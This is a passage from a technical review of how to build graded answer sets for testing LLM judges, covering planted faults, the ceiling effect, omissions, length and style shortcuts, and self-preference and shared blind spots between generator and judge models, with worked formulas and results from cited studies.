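Suppose an answer explains the Moon's phases correctly but says that the Moon orbits the Earth about once a week. It is slightly worse than the good answer, while the paragraph about the Apollo landings is much worse. Real answers often contain small faults like the wrong orbit time, but testers usually leave them out of graded sets because a generator can't control quality that precisely, and some answers meant to be worse would turn out to be better.

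### The trade-off in numbers

A simple model shows how the size of the quality gap affects the labels and the judge's result. Quality is on a scale from 1 to 5, and the intended grades of two answers differ by d points. The quality of each answer the generator produces differs from its intended grade by a random error with standard deviation g. The judge's score adds another random error, with standard deviation j.

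If these errors are independent and normally distributed, their variances add up. Each score has variance g² + j², so the difference between the two scores has mean d and variance 2(g² + j²). The judge agrees with the intended order when the difference is positive, which has probability

Φ(d / √(2(g² + j²))),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With g = 0.5, the formula gives these results:

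| Gap d | Perfect judge (j = 0) | Good judge (j = 0.5) | Noisy judge (j = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 97.1% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 97.7% | 89.7% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 84.1% | 73.6% |
| 0.5 | 76.0% | 69.1% | 62.4% |

A perfect judge ranks answers by their actual quality, so it disagrees with the intended order only when the label is wrong. At a gap of 3 points, about one label in 90,000 is wrong. At half a point, 24% are wrong, so no judge can score above 76% on average.

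Large gaps keep the labels reliable, but they also make it harder to tell judges apart. The noisy judge's errors are twice as large as the good one's, yet at a gap of 3 points their results differ by less than 3 percentage points. Baturova and colleagues' borrowed answers produced the same ceiling effect, which gets worse as judges improve. At a gap of 3 points, judges with j = 0.25 and j = 0.5 would score 99.99% and 99.87%, and a tester would need roughly 3,000 questions to distinguish that difference from chance. At a gap of 1 point, they would score 90% and 84%, and about 300 questions would be enough.

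Very small gaps don't separate judges well either, because wrong labels pull every result towards 50%. In this example, the good and noisy judges differ most, by about 11 points, when the gap is about 1.2.

The formula covers only random errors. A judge that attributes the Moon's phases to the Earth's shadow will make that mistake every time, however large the intended gap. The gap is a difference in quality, so it depends little on how much of the text changes. One wrong digit in a medicine dose can make a safe answer dangerous. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested judges on planted clinical faults and found that the medical model MedGemma 27B did worse than the general-purpose Gemma 3 27B, particularly on wrong doses.

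### Obvious damage that a weak judge accepted

Some judges fail even when the gap is large. In *YESciEval*, D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch (2025) had four open models answer science questions by summarising the abstracts of relevant papers. They then made two damaged versions of each answer, one subtle and one extreme, for each of nine criteria, such as conciseness, completeness and correctness. To damage correctness, they added sentences from an answer on a related topic for the subtle version and sports news for the extreme one. For example, they ended a paragraph about nitrogen fixation in the Pacific Ocean with news of the United States winning Olympic gold in basketball.

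Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, still gave the answers with sports news an average of more than 4 out of 5 for correctness. Training it on scores for undamaged answers made it even more generous, and a second round on damaged answers alone made it too harsh. When the second round included both kinds of answers, it scored undamaged ones fairly high, subtly damaged ones at about 3 and extremely damaged ones at about 1. The training had rewarded scores of 1 for extreme damage and at most 3 for subtle damage, so this shows only that the judge learned the intended scale.

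It is less clear whether the scale is right. The correctness criterion covers how well an answer represents the abstracts, and a sentence about basketball leaves the rest of the summary as accurate as before, so a person might well give the summary a 4. D'Souza and colleagues swapped the last two sentences to damage cohesion subtly, but this may sometimes do no harm. They used no human scores, so nobody checked how large the quality gaps were.

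### Small faults in 2024

Doddapaneni and colleagues had people check every altered answer. The faults fall into 22 categories, and many are small, such as changing 1987 to 1887, giving 2 + 3 as 6, or leaving out an important fact. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo, a leading judge at the time, missed the fault.

| What GPT-4 Turbo had to judge | Long-form writing | Facts | Following instructions | Reasoning |
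|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no rubric | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% |
| One answer, with a rubric | 85% | 73% | 80% | 33% |
| Two answers, with a criterion and rules | 64% | 42% | 61% | 32% |
| One answer, with a reference answer | 26% | 11% | 49% | 4% |

On average, the judges tested missed over half of the faults. These judges are now very old, but two of the problems with measuring small gaps still apply.

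One reason for the high miss rates was that the rubric had only three score levels, and a wrong date may not seem worth a whole level. Extending the scale to five levels helped slightly, so the scale was only part of the reason. Judges also sometimes described the fault in their explanation but left the score unchanged.

The other problem is that an overly strict judge can look accurate. In the last row of the table, a judge misses a fault if it gives the faulty answer a perfect score, so a judge that never gives perfect scores can't miss anything. Llama 3 70B missed at most 5% of the faults in any column, but it also gave a perfect score to only 13% of the answers with harmless changes, such as a faithful paraphrase. If the study hadn't included those answers, Llama 3 70B would have looked like its best judge.

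When a judge compares two answers directly, it tends to declare a tie if the gap in quality is small. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models compare passages of different relevance to a search query. Ties became more common as the passages' relevance grades got closer. On one collection, even the least accurate judge was right more than 85% of the time when it picked a winner. The judges' stated confidence was not a useful sign of whether they were wrong. On another collection, a Gemma model's average confidence was 0.979 when it was right and 0.964 when it was wrong.

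### The ceiling effect in JUDGEREVA

JUDGEREVA is a set of 2,092 answer pairs that shows the ceiling effect clearly. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, took questions with known answers on medicine, law, mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge. GPT-4o expanded the correct answers into short explanations where necessary, then wrote a flawed version with one of four planted errors:

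- a fabricated fact
- a reversed logical relationship, such as cause and effect
- an overclaim, in which a qualified statement becomes absolute
- an omission, in which an essential condition disappears.

There are 523 pairs for each kind of error. To keep the errors small, GPT-4o also rated their subtlety from 1 to 5 in a separate call, and the program tried again up to three times if the rating was below 4. About 79% of the flawed answers were rated 4 or higher. One of the researchers read the 431 that were rated lower and confirmed that each contained the intended error.

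Even so, most of the seven judges got over 90% on most measures, so Li and colleagues built a harder subset. Gemini 2.5 Pro added a minor flaw to the correct answer and one or two true statements to the flawed one. This worked for 139 of about 288 pairs. The full-set results in the next table were calculated by averaging the paper's figures for the four kinds of error.

| Judge | Full set | Hard subset | Omissions in full set | Omissions in hard subset |
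|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 76% | 86% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 72% | 92% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 71% | 94% | 38% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96% | 70% | 93% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 68% | 95% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 60% | 94% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86% | 51% | 95% | 52% |

The range of judges' scores widens from about 10 points on the full set to 25 on the hard subset. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B have the same average on the full set but differ by 9 points on the hard subset. The hard subset still doesn't separate the top four judges, because it has only 139 pairs and each result is uncertain by about 6 or 7 points either way.

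The low scores may also reflect wrong labels. Adding a flaw to the correct answer and true information to the flawed one could make the flawed one better. This is most likely with omissions, because an answer that lacks one condition but includes two extra facts may be more useful overall. Five of the seven judges picked the intended answer in fewer than 40% of these pairs, where guessing would give 50%, so they may have had good reasons for preferring the other answer. None of the quality checks that Li and colleagues describe tests whether the intended answer is still the better one in the hardened pairs.

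A second hard subset contains the 245 pairs on which at least one of the seven judges had failed. This selection guarantees low scores for the judges whose mistakes decided it, so the subset can't give a fair comparison. The subset that Gemini hardened avoids this problem because its construction didn't depend on the judges' mistakes.

### Difficulty is hard to predict

JUDGEREVA's subtlety ratings did little to predict which pairs judges would find difficult. The rank correlation between subtlety and the judges' results was −0.115, so judges did worse on subtler errors, as expected, but only slightly. The correlation was weak partly because neither measure varied much. Most ratings were 4 or higher, and every judge was right on 88% of the pairs. But when a different model wrote the flawed answers, the judges' scores fell even though the subtlety ratings hardly changed, so the ratings clearly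 don't capture everything that makes a pair difficult.

People's sense of which answers are difficult to judge may not help either. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) compared human and model judgments of 1,600 summaries. Humans and models agreed moderately on which summaries were good, with a correlation of 0.37. After accounting for quality, they hardly agreed at all on which were difficult to judge, with a correlation of 0.04 for models with at least 7 billion parameters. A tester therefore has to try the answers on some judges to find out how difficult they are.

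Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, did this with the real student answers from Dzikovska and colleagues' competition. Seventeen small open models sorted the answers into the five original categories, with a reference answer in the prompt. The researchers then fitted a model from educational testing in which the probability that grader i is right about answer j is

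σ(θᵢ − bⱼ + u).

Here θᵢ is the grader's ability, bⱼ is the answer's difficulty, and u accounts for a grader being better or worse at a particular question. The function σ turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty and u is zero, the grader has a 50% chance of being right.

They divided the answers into five equal groups by difficulty. In the second-hardest group of the electronics answers, OpenChat-3.5 got 67% right and Llama 3.1 8B almost none. In the hardest group, OpenChat got only 13%. As in the formula for quality gaps, then, the answers that best separate graders are not always the hardest ones. (Because the difficulty estimates come from the same graders' mistakes, some decline from group to group is inevitable. The useful finding is that graders decline at different rates.)

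When answers were difficult, the graders also increasingly labelled correct, contradictory and irrelevant ones "partially correct incomplete", and they often labelled truly incomplete ones correct. In a graded set, such mistakes would mostly affect the comparison between good and partly correct answers.

### Omissions

The kind of fault can matter more than its size. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether judges could find faults in notes of medical consultations. They made 500 pairs of notes that differed in one fault, which was either an added or altered statement or a missing fact. The judge scored each note separately, with the consultation transcript to check it against.

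Fox and colleagues tried eight versions of the judge, with different instructions and scales. Counting ties as half, the versions gave the lower score to the note with an added or altered statement in 79% to 94% of pairs. They gave the lower score to the note with an omission in 50% to 63% of pairs, which is close to guessing. The best version ranked more pairs correctly when the missing fact was critical (68%) than when it was peripheral (57%), but both figures were well below its 94% for additions and alterations of all kinds. The judges in this test had to answer without reasoning first, but a judge from the Gemini family that did reason showed the same pattern.

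This is probably because an added error gives the judge a sentence to check, while an omission does not. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar imbalance in sets of acceptable answers. Models noticed added wrong items six to seven times as often as removed correct ones.

JUDGEREVA's full set seems to contradict this, since judges chose correctly in 86% to 95% of pairs with an omission. But those judges saw both answers together, so they could use the complete answer to see what the other one lacked. A judge that marks one answer at a time can't make that comparison unless the prompt includes a reference answer.

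The most helpful method in Fox and colleagues' study was to have the judge list the facts in the transcript and then check whether the note included each one. Given these instructions and some room to reason, the judge caught 37% of the notes with omissions in a single call and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. The best of the eight original versions that gave scores caught 8%, with about the same false-alarm rate. A tester could adapt this method to a graded set by having the judge first list the points in the reference answer.

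Small omissions are also difficult to make. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. The rest failed mostly because the note still contained the fact or no longer read naturally. The Moon answer could have the same problem. If the statement that the Sun lights the half of the Moon facing it is deleted, a later phrase still mentions "the lit half", and a judge could reasonably decide that little is missing.

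### Mistakes that nobody planted

One way to get close pairs with reliable labels is to collect real mistakes instead of planting them. For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times each. The questions came from existing tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, all with a way to check the result. The researchers kept only the questions that GPT-4o had answered both correctly and incorrectly, and paired one answer of each kind, which produced 350 pairs.

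The two answers in a pair come from the same model and are similar in style, but one is right and the other is wrong. The labels are based on the known solution, so they don't depend on the generator writing a bad answer when asked to. This keeps g in the formula close to zero even though the two answers look alike.

A judge saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if it was consistent. GPT-4o succeeded on 56.6% of pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 64.3%. Tan and colleagues describe GPT-4o's result as just slightly better than random guessing, which they put at 50%. That baseline fits a judge that always prefers the same answer for some irrelevant reason. A judge that tossed a coin each time would get both orders right in only 25% of pairs, so GPT-4o detected real differences in many of them.

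Models that reason at length before answering did much better. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% with low reasoning effort and 80.9% with high effort. The results also depended on whether a judge could solve the problems itself. GPT-4o solved 55% of the problems and judged 57% of the pairs correctly, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 65% and judged 64% correctly. Solving and judging scores matched less closely within subjects. GPT-4o was better at judging mathematics than at solving it (75% against 59%), but worse at judging code than at writing it (60% against 74%).

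This method puts the model that wrote the answers at a disadvantage, because it selects questions on which that model is unreliable. When Tan and colleagues built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score dropped from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. The answers should come from a model that isn't one of the judges being compared. The method also needs questions with checkable results, so it doesn't work for most open-ended questions.

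### Claims that are slightly too strong

People, too, are unsure how to label some small faults. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) describes a pilot study of assistants that answer from supplied reference material. Each question had three parts, and the material often covered only some of them. A judge had to decide, among other things, whether the assistant had answered a part from the material alone or had also added an unsupported claim.

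The difficult cases were answers that slightly overstated the material. For example, the material might state that most programmes require a score of 6.5 in an English test, while the answer states that "the score needed is 6.5", which implies that all programmes require it.

Mohammadi labelled three samples of 30 parts each without seeing the judge's verdicts. In the first round, before the rubric had a category for added claims, he and the judge agreed on 28. In the second round, with the new category, they agreed on 18. In the third, with more detailed rules, he agreed with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 20 and with the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 22.

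He then reread the ten third-round disagreements with Claude Haiku 4.5. The judge had missed three strengthened claims, but he had wrongly flagged three close paraphrases himself, and in two other cases he thought the judge's reading was better. The last two were borderline. So at least half of the judge's apparent errors were not clearly errors. The same person wrote the rubric and labelled everything, so the exact figures matter less than the fact that careful human labels were wrong this often.

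The choice of judge also changed the study's main comparison. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, one assistant handled 10 percentage points more of the parts correctly than the other (95% interval: 1 to 19). With Claude Sonnet 5.5, a stronger judge that found more added claims in both assistants' answers, this apparent advantage disappeared, and the difference was −2 points (−11 to 8).

In JUDGEREVA, by contrast, judges correctly assessed 94% to 99% of the pairs with an overclaim. They could compare the overclaim with the properly qualified statement, and GPT-4o had written the errors on request. Mohammadi's judges had to find natural overclaims in single answers, which is closer to most real marking.

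### Results from newer judges

Newer judges have made the ceiling effect worse, and answer pairs that were hard enough for the judges of 2024 may soon be too easy. Li and colleagues also ran their seven judges on JudgeBench, where Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct answer in both orders in 87% of pairs, compared with 51% for GPT-4o.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The judges were given the correct answers in the prompt and marked 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions in many fields. Each model was tested with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort, and the resulting 60 versions of the judge had an average accuracy of 96.5%.

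The way the researchers labelled the answers inflates this figure. If at least 90% of the versions gave the same verdict on an answer, that verdict became the label. All 60 versions agreed on 429 answers, so all of them were right about those by definition. Between 90% and 100% agreed on another 124. The average accuracy would therefore have been at least 90% even if every version had been wrong about the remaining 47, which the researchers labelled by hand. The choice of model and prompt mattered more on these ambiguous answers.

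Among judges with similar accuracy, some erred mostly by accepting wrong answers and others mostly by rejecting right ones. The share of a judge's mistakes that were too lenient could shift by up to 56 percentage points when the model changed.

A newer model isn't necessarily a better judge. On the pairs of conversations in RankJudge, which differ by a single flaw, Tang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 did substantially better than its successor, Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 seemed to decide too quickly, and none of the four other prompts they tried brought it up to the older model's level. Combining several judges can help a little. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, the best single judge scored 0.81 on a measure of how well it separated faulty from sound records, and six judges combined scored about 0.85.

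### Combining large and small gaps

A tester can keep the usual four grades as a first check and add a smaller collection of close pairs whose order people have confirmed. It could work like this:

1. Run every judge on the answers with large gaps. The labels are reliable there, so a judge that gets more than a few pairs wrong isn't worth testing further.
2. Make close pairs by changing a good answer in one place. Use equal numbers of fabricated details, reversed relationships, overclaims and omissions. For the Moon answer, the changes might be an orbit of "about once a week", or "exactly 30 days" in place of "about once a month".
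3. Add pairs in which the change is harmless, such as a paraphrase, to catch judges that mark everything down.
4. Have two people compare the answers in each pair without seeing the labels. They should decide which answer is better overall, or that the two are equal, since confirming that the error is present doesn't show that it makes the answer worse.
5. Try the pairs on a few judges that won't take part in the final comparison. If they get nearly everything right, make the errors smaller and have people check the new pairs.
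6. Report the results separately for each kind of error, along with the number of pairs that people rejected.

The human check makes the close pairs much more informative. If it removed all variation in realised quality (g = 0), the good judge from the first table would score 92% at a gap of 1 point and the noisy one 76%. That is a difference of 16 points, up from about 11 without the check. At a gap of half a point, they would score 76% and 64%. A perfect judge would score 100% at any gap, so every failure would be the judge's error. Real checks won't remove all the variation, as Mohammadi's mistakes show, but they should bring the results closer to these figures.

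The cost depends mainly on the number of close pairs. If two people each checked 50 pairs for each of the four kinds of error, they would make 400 comparisons. At five minutes per comparison and the $500 an hour that Unell and colleagues assume for a medical expert, that would cost about $17,000. Teachers or students could check simpler subjects for far less. Fifty pairs are enough to find a serious weakness but not to rank similar judges. If a judge gets 40 of 50 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 67% to 89%. If it gets 160 of 200 right, the interval is 74% to 85%.

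Two judges might both score 99% on large gaps and 60% on omissions, but differ on fabricated details, where the first scores 90% and the second 75%. The first would be the better choice for marking history questions. Neither would be suitable for marking safety instructions, where a missing warning can matter more than a wrong date.

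## Shortcuts and shared blind spots that distort the result

The four answers about the Moon's phases have 58, 49, 46 and 42 words, from good down to nonsensical. A program that scored answers only by length would rank them perfectly. For one question, this could easily be a coincidence. But if the pattern runs through a whole graded set, a judge can get a high result by preferring long answers, without assessing whether they are correct.

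Answers of different grades may also differ in fluency, formatting, hedging or the number of words they share with the question. If the generator and the judge are similar models, they may have the same misconceptions.

### Surface features that reveal the grade

HaluEval, a collection of ordinary answers from ChatGPT and wrong ones written on request, shows how strong these cues can be. According to *Chainpoll* (2023), a paper on detecting false statements by language models, the wrong answers to its questions averaged 66 characters and the ordinary ones 14. About 90% of the ordinary answers had fewer than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the wrong ones. If both kinds are equally common, marking answers under 25 characters correct and all others wrong gives the right result about 92.5% of the time. This rule would be useless on mistakes that models make naturally, so *Chainpoll* left HaluEval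 out of its tests.

*PARALLAX* (2026) measured such cues with a baseline that uses only the text of the answers. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The baseline scored 0.98 on HaluEval and 0.89 on an expert-labelled legal collection. It may pick up some meaning as well as style, so shortcuts may not fully explain these scores.

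Answers written by people can have the same fault. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version of Lin and colleagues' test with the questions hidden. *Judging by the Cover*, an audit of the same test, found that 25% of true answers open with a negation such as "No", compared with 6% of false ones, so such an answer is true about 81% of the time. The test's creators responded with a new version, described in *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA*, which pairs each correct answer with a wrong one of similar length and format where possible.

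The cues can differ between parts of one collection. *UNMASK* (2026) searched for them in six parts of RewardBench 2, a test for automatic judges. In one part, nine of the ten strongest signs of a rejected answer were features such as length and formatting rather than particular words. In another, none of 95 candidate features predicted the label, though the search may have missed cues it couldn't express.

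A shortcut can also make a judge look worse than it is. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that most of the judges it tested marked answers down for phrases that express doubt, even though the answers were just as correct. The prompt for the shadow answer includes an instruction to state the error with confidence. If the good answer contains "probably", a judge with this bias may prefer the shadow answer even if it can identify the correct cause of the phases.

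A preference for long answers can also help or hurt a judge's accuracy. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that models' incorrect answers tend to be longer, and that length alone often detected them as well as or better than elaborate methods. A judge that prefers long answers would do well on the Moon answers but badly on these incorrect ones.

### Testing the set with trivial scorers

A tester can look for shortcuts before running any judge:

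1. Score every answer in three ways that ignore correctness: its number of words, the share of the question's words that it contains, and the average probability that a small language model gives to each of its tokens.
2. For each pair of grades, calculate how often each scorer puts the better answer first. A result of 20% is as worrying as 80%, because a judge could use the same cue in reverse.
3. With 100 questions, look into any result outside the range from 40% to 60%, where a useless scorer will usually fall. Four grades form six pairs, so three scorers give 18 results, and one may be outside the range by chance.
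4. Rewrite the answers to remove the difference, then run the scorers again.

Word overlap shows why the second step tests both directions. The nonsensical answer about the Moon contains all three main words of the question (counting "shows" as "show"), while the other answers contain only "Moon". The nonsensical answer therefore ranks first if the scorer rewards overlap and last if it penalises overlap.

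Text probability can reveal differences that are hard to see. In *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026), a paper on models that reason about sound, the model being trained had an average loss per token of 2.51 on wrong reasoning written on request and 0.77 on its own wrong reasoning, or typical token probabilities of about 8% and 46%. Part of this gap is expected because a model usually assigns high probability to its own text, but a judge that favours familiar text could use the difference.

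The simplest way to match answers is to keep only pairs that are already similar. *reWordBench* (2025) did this to check whether a scoring model owed its advantage to longer responses. It kept pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens, and the advantage remained, with win rates of 52% to 58%, but this left only 100 to 250 pairs in each comparison. With a graded set, regenerating mismatched answers is better than discarding them.

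The tester can also balance a feature instead of matching it. If the good answer is longer on half of the questions and shorter on the other half, length no longer predicts the correct grade. Comparing the judge's accuracy on the two halves also shows how much it relies on length. A judge that is right 90% of the time when the good answer is longer and 60% when it is shorter averages 75%, but clearly depends on length.

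Li and colleagues measured this effect in JUDGEREVA by having GPT-4o expand each flawed answer to about twice its length while the correct answer stayed the same. As the judge, GPT-4o was right about both the original pair and a more formal rewrite of it 90% of the time, but it was right about both the original and the padded pair only 62% of the time. Padding the flawed answer therefore changed at least 28% of its verdicts from right to wrong. Padding hardly affected Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 94% and 93% on the same two measures.

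Some differences can't be removed, because nonsense is improbable text and an off-topic answer usually shares few words with the question. Matching is most useful for the good and partly correct answers, because comparing them is supposed to test knowledge.

### Rewrites that should leave the score unchanged

A tester could also change an answer's wording or format while keeping its quality the same. For example, they could turn the good answer about the Moon into a list, make it more formal or add "as far as we know", and see whether the score changes.

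*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that makes 16 kinds of harmless edit to the answer, the question, the rubric or the judge's instructions. It also makes seven kinds of damaging edit, including an unsupported claim, a factual inconsistency, a missing requirement and an unnecessary refusal. A separate model checks most of the model-written edits. The judge also marks each original several times to show how much its verdicts vary without any edit.

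Whether an edit is harmless depends on the rubric. For example, when the tool planned a test with a rubric that rewarded depth, it left out edits that lengthen or shorten answers, because these could legitimately change the score.

Hassell and colleagues tested three judges on three tasks: scoring conversations from 1 to 10 (MT-Bench), choosing the better of two answers that drew on web searches (Search Arena), and marking school mathematics as correct or incorrect (GSM8K). Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Moonshot's Kimi K3 each wrote a full set of edits. The table gives the results for Qwen's edits first, then Kimi's.

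| Task | Judge | Harmless edits that changed the verdict | Degradations detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 6.0%, 5.7% | 62.9%, 65.4% |
| MT-Bench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11.7%, 12.2% | 65.4%, 68.9% |
| MT-Bench | Gemma 3 4B | 2.8%, 2.4% | 47.4%, 53.0% |
| Search Arena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 10.5%, 10.5% | not tested |
| Search Arena | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 8.6%, 8.1% | not tested |
| Search Arena | Gemma 3 4B | 16.0%, 13.8% | not tested |
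| GSM8K | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.7%, 0.7% | 41.1%, 54.9% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.3%, 0.6% | 48.6%, 67.6% |
| GSM8K | Gemma 3 4B | 3.9%, 3.6% | 10.0%, 9.2% |

Search Arena has no degradation results because damaging one of two answers doesn't necessarily make it the worse one.

Judges that were accurate or consistent on the original answers were not always robust when those answers were edited. Gemma's verdicts on unedited Search Arena pairs changed in at most 0.4% of repeat runs, but harmless edits changed 14% to 16% of its verdicts. On GSM8K, it graded about 90% of the original answers correctly but detected only about 10% of the degradations. On MT-Bench, the small Gemma model was the most stable judge under harmless edits and the worst at detecting degradations. A tester has to measure both, because a judge that gave every answer the same score would pass every test with harmless edits.

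### How much the generator changes the result

Switching between Qwen and Kimi changed how often degradations were detected by an average of 7.5 percentage points, and how often harmless edits changed a verdict by 0.5 points. These figures exaggerate the contrast because harmless edits rarely changed a verdict. Relative to the average rates, the changes are about 15% and 8%.

The average of 7.5 also comes mainly from two GSM8K results. GPT-5.6 Luna detected 14 points more of Kimi's degradations than of Qwen's, and DeepSeek detected 19 points more. The MT-Bench differences of 2.5 to 5.6 points are less convincing, because the judges' accuracy on unedited MT-Bench items, which the generator can't affect, differed by up to 2.4 points between the two sets of runs. DeepSeek came first and Gemma last with either generator. Neither generator served as a judge, so the differences can't come from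 a judge preferring its own text.

Li and colleagues found a much larger effect when they changed the generator for part of JUDGEREVA. GPT-4o had written the original flawed answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote new ones for 200 of the questions, 50 for each kind of error, using the same instructions and correct answers. Every judge did worse on Claude's versions, by 17.8 points on average, and Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on fabricated facts fell by 40 points.

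The rankings of the seven judges were much more consistent between the two versions. The rank correlation was 1.00 for fabricated facts, 0.91 for reversed logic and 0.84 for overclaims. It was only 0.25 for omissions, but the judges' scores on Claude's omissions were all within 10 points, which is too close to rank them with 50 pairs. A claim that a judge catches 90% of fabricated facts therefore depends heavily on who fabricated them, and it is safer to claim only that one judge catches more than another.

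### Shared ignorance and self-preference

A judge may accept a faulty answer from its own model because it has the same misconception (shared ignorance) or because it favours text that resembles its own (self-preference). The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) illustrates shared ignorance with a GPT-based judge that gives high scores to clinical text written by GPT because neither model recognises the errors in it.

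In a graded set, shared ignorance takes effect before the judge sees anything. A generator that believes a false statement won't choose it as an error for a partly correct answer, so the set never tests the judge on it. This raises the measured accuracy. If a share u of the mistakes in real answers are ones that neither model recognises, and the judge catches a share a of the others, it catches only

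(1 − u)a

of all real mistakes. With u at 10% and a at 90%, the graded set shows 90%, but the true figure is 81%.

Self-preference can move the measured accuracy up or down, depending on who wrote the two answers in a pair:

| Answers written by the judge's own model | Effect on measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| Both | Mostly cancels out |
| Only the better one | Raises it |
| Only the worse one | Lowers it |

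The last case is common when a tester uses an expert's answer as the good one and has a model write the others. Even when one model wrote both answers, the effect doesn't always cancel out. If the judge adds a point to each and the scale stops at 5, answers that would otherwise score 5 and 4 both get a 5.

Self-preference is difficult to measure separately from shared ignorance. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Seven of the eight judges still did so when the prompt had no rubric, and judges favoured answers from their own model family about as much as they favoured their own. But a judge that believes a false claim will rank an answer containing it higher than better-informed judges do, whoever wrote it.

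Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two. They took questions on which the judge had given a worse answer than another model, and recorded the probability that it would still choose its own. They then replaced the judge's answer with an equally wrong or inferior one from a third model. Self-preference is the difference

P(judge chooses its own bad answer) − P(judge chooses another model's bad answer).

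A judge that merely can't tell which answer is right should choose both bad answers equally often, so the difference should be zero.

On a set of multiple-choice questions, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers with a probability of 35.5%, and replacing them with another model's wrong answers changed this by only 0.3 points. For Llama 3.3 70B, the probability was 65.4% and fell by 23.3 points with the same replacement. Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this control. More of it tended to remain in larger models, and asking judges to reason first did not reliably reduce it. The models are old, so the share may differ for current judges.

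In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections made by models instead of text written by models, so writing style played no part. In blind tests, the judges' preference for their own selections disappeared, and after controlling for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, the researchers found a small bias in the opposite direction. But labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, even if the label was false. The judge's prompt should therefore never say where an answer came from. Hiding the source doesn't always remove the bias, since in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* it was just as strong without names and fell slightly, by about 8%, when the judges saw them.

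### Judges that didn't favour their own work

Two of the studies that planted faults tested for self-preference and found none. GPT-4o wrote the flawed answers in JUDGEREVA but ranked sixth of the seven judges on them. That rank doesn't rule out an advantage, because GPT-4o might have ranked even lower on answers it hadn't written.

The switch to Claude's errors is a better test of whether GPT-4o benefited from having written the original errors. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B had the same average accuracy on the full set, so if GPT-4o had benefited, its accuracy should have fallen more than Llama's after the switch. Averaged over the four kinds of error, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 22.3 points and Llama's by 22.5.

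D'Souza and colleagues had each of four models score the undamaged science answers that all four had written. No judge showed a bias towards its own answers. All of them, including Qwen 2.5 72B itself, preferred Qwen's, which suggests that Qwen's answers were better. The comparison didn't include the damaged answers, so it doesn't show whether a judge is more lenient about errors in its own text.

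### Similar models from different companies

Like a validator, a judge from a different company can still share the generator's mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are by comparing their answers to multiple-choice questions. Their formula is

κ = (c − e) / (1 − e),

where c is the probability that two models choose the same option and e is the agreement expected from independent models that are equally accurate. A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than their accuracy would predict, and 1 means that they always agree.

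Suppose two models each get 80% of questions right, and each question has five options. Independent models would both be right 64% of the time. They would choose the same wrong option another 1% of the time, because both are wrong on 4% of questions and there are four wrong options. So e is 65%. If the models actually agree on 79% of questions, κ is 0.14/0.35, or 0.4. (The full version uses the probabilities that the models give to each option.)

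Nine judges then marked free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without reference answers. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. More accurate models also tend to be more similar to good judges, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B judged 71% of the answers by its smaller relative, Qwen 2.5 7B, correct and 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version, getting 51% right to the small Qwen model's 41%.

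Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, but much of it could be shared ignorance. Their measure counts shared mistakes, and a judge without a reference answer will naturally accept mistakes it would make itself. The study shows a correlation and can't establish the cause.

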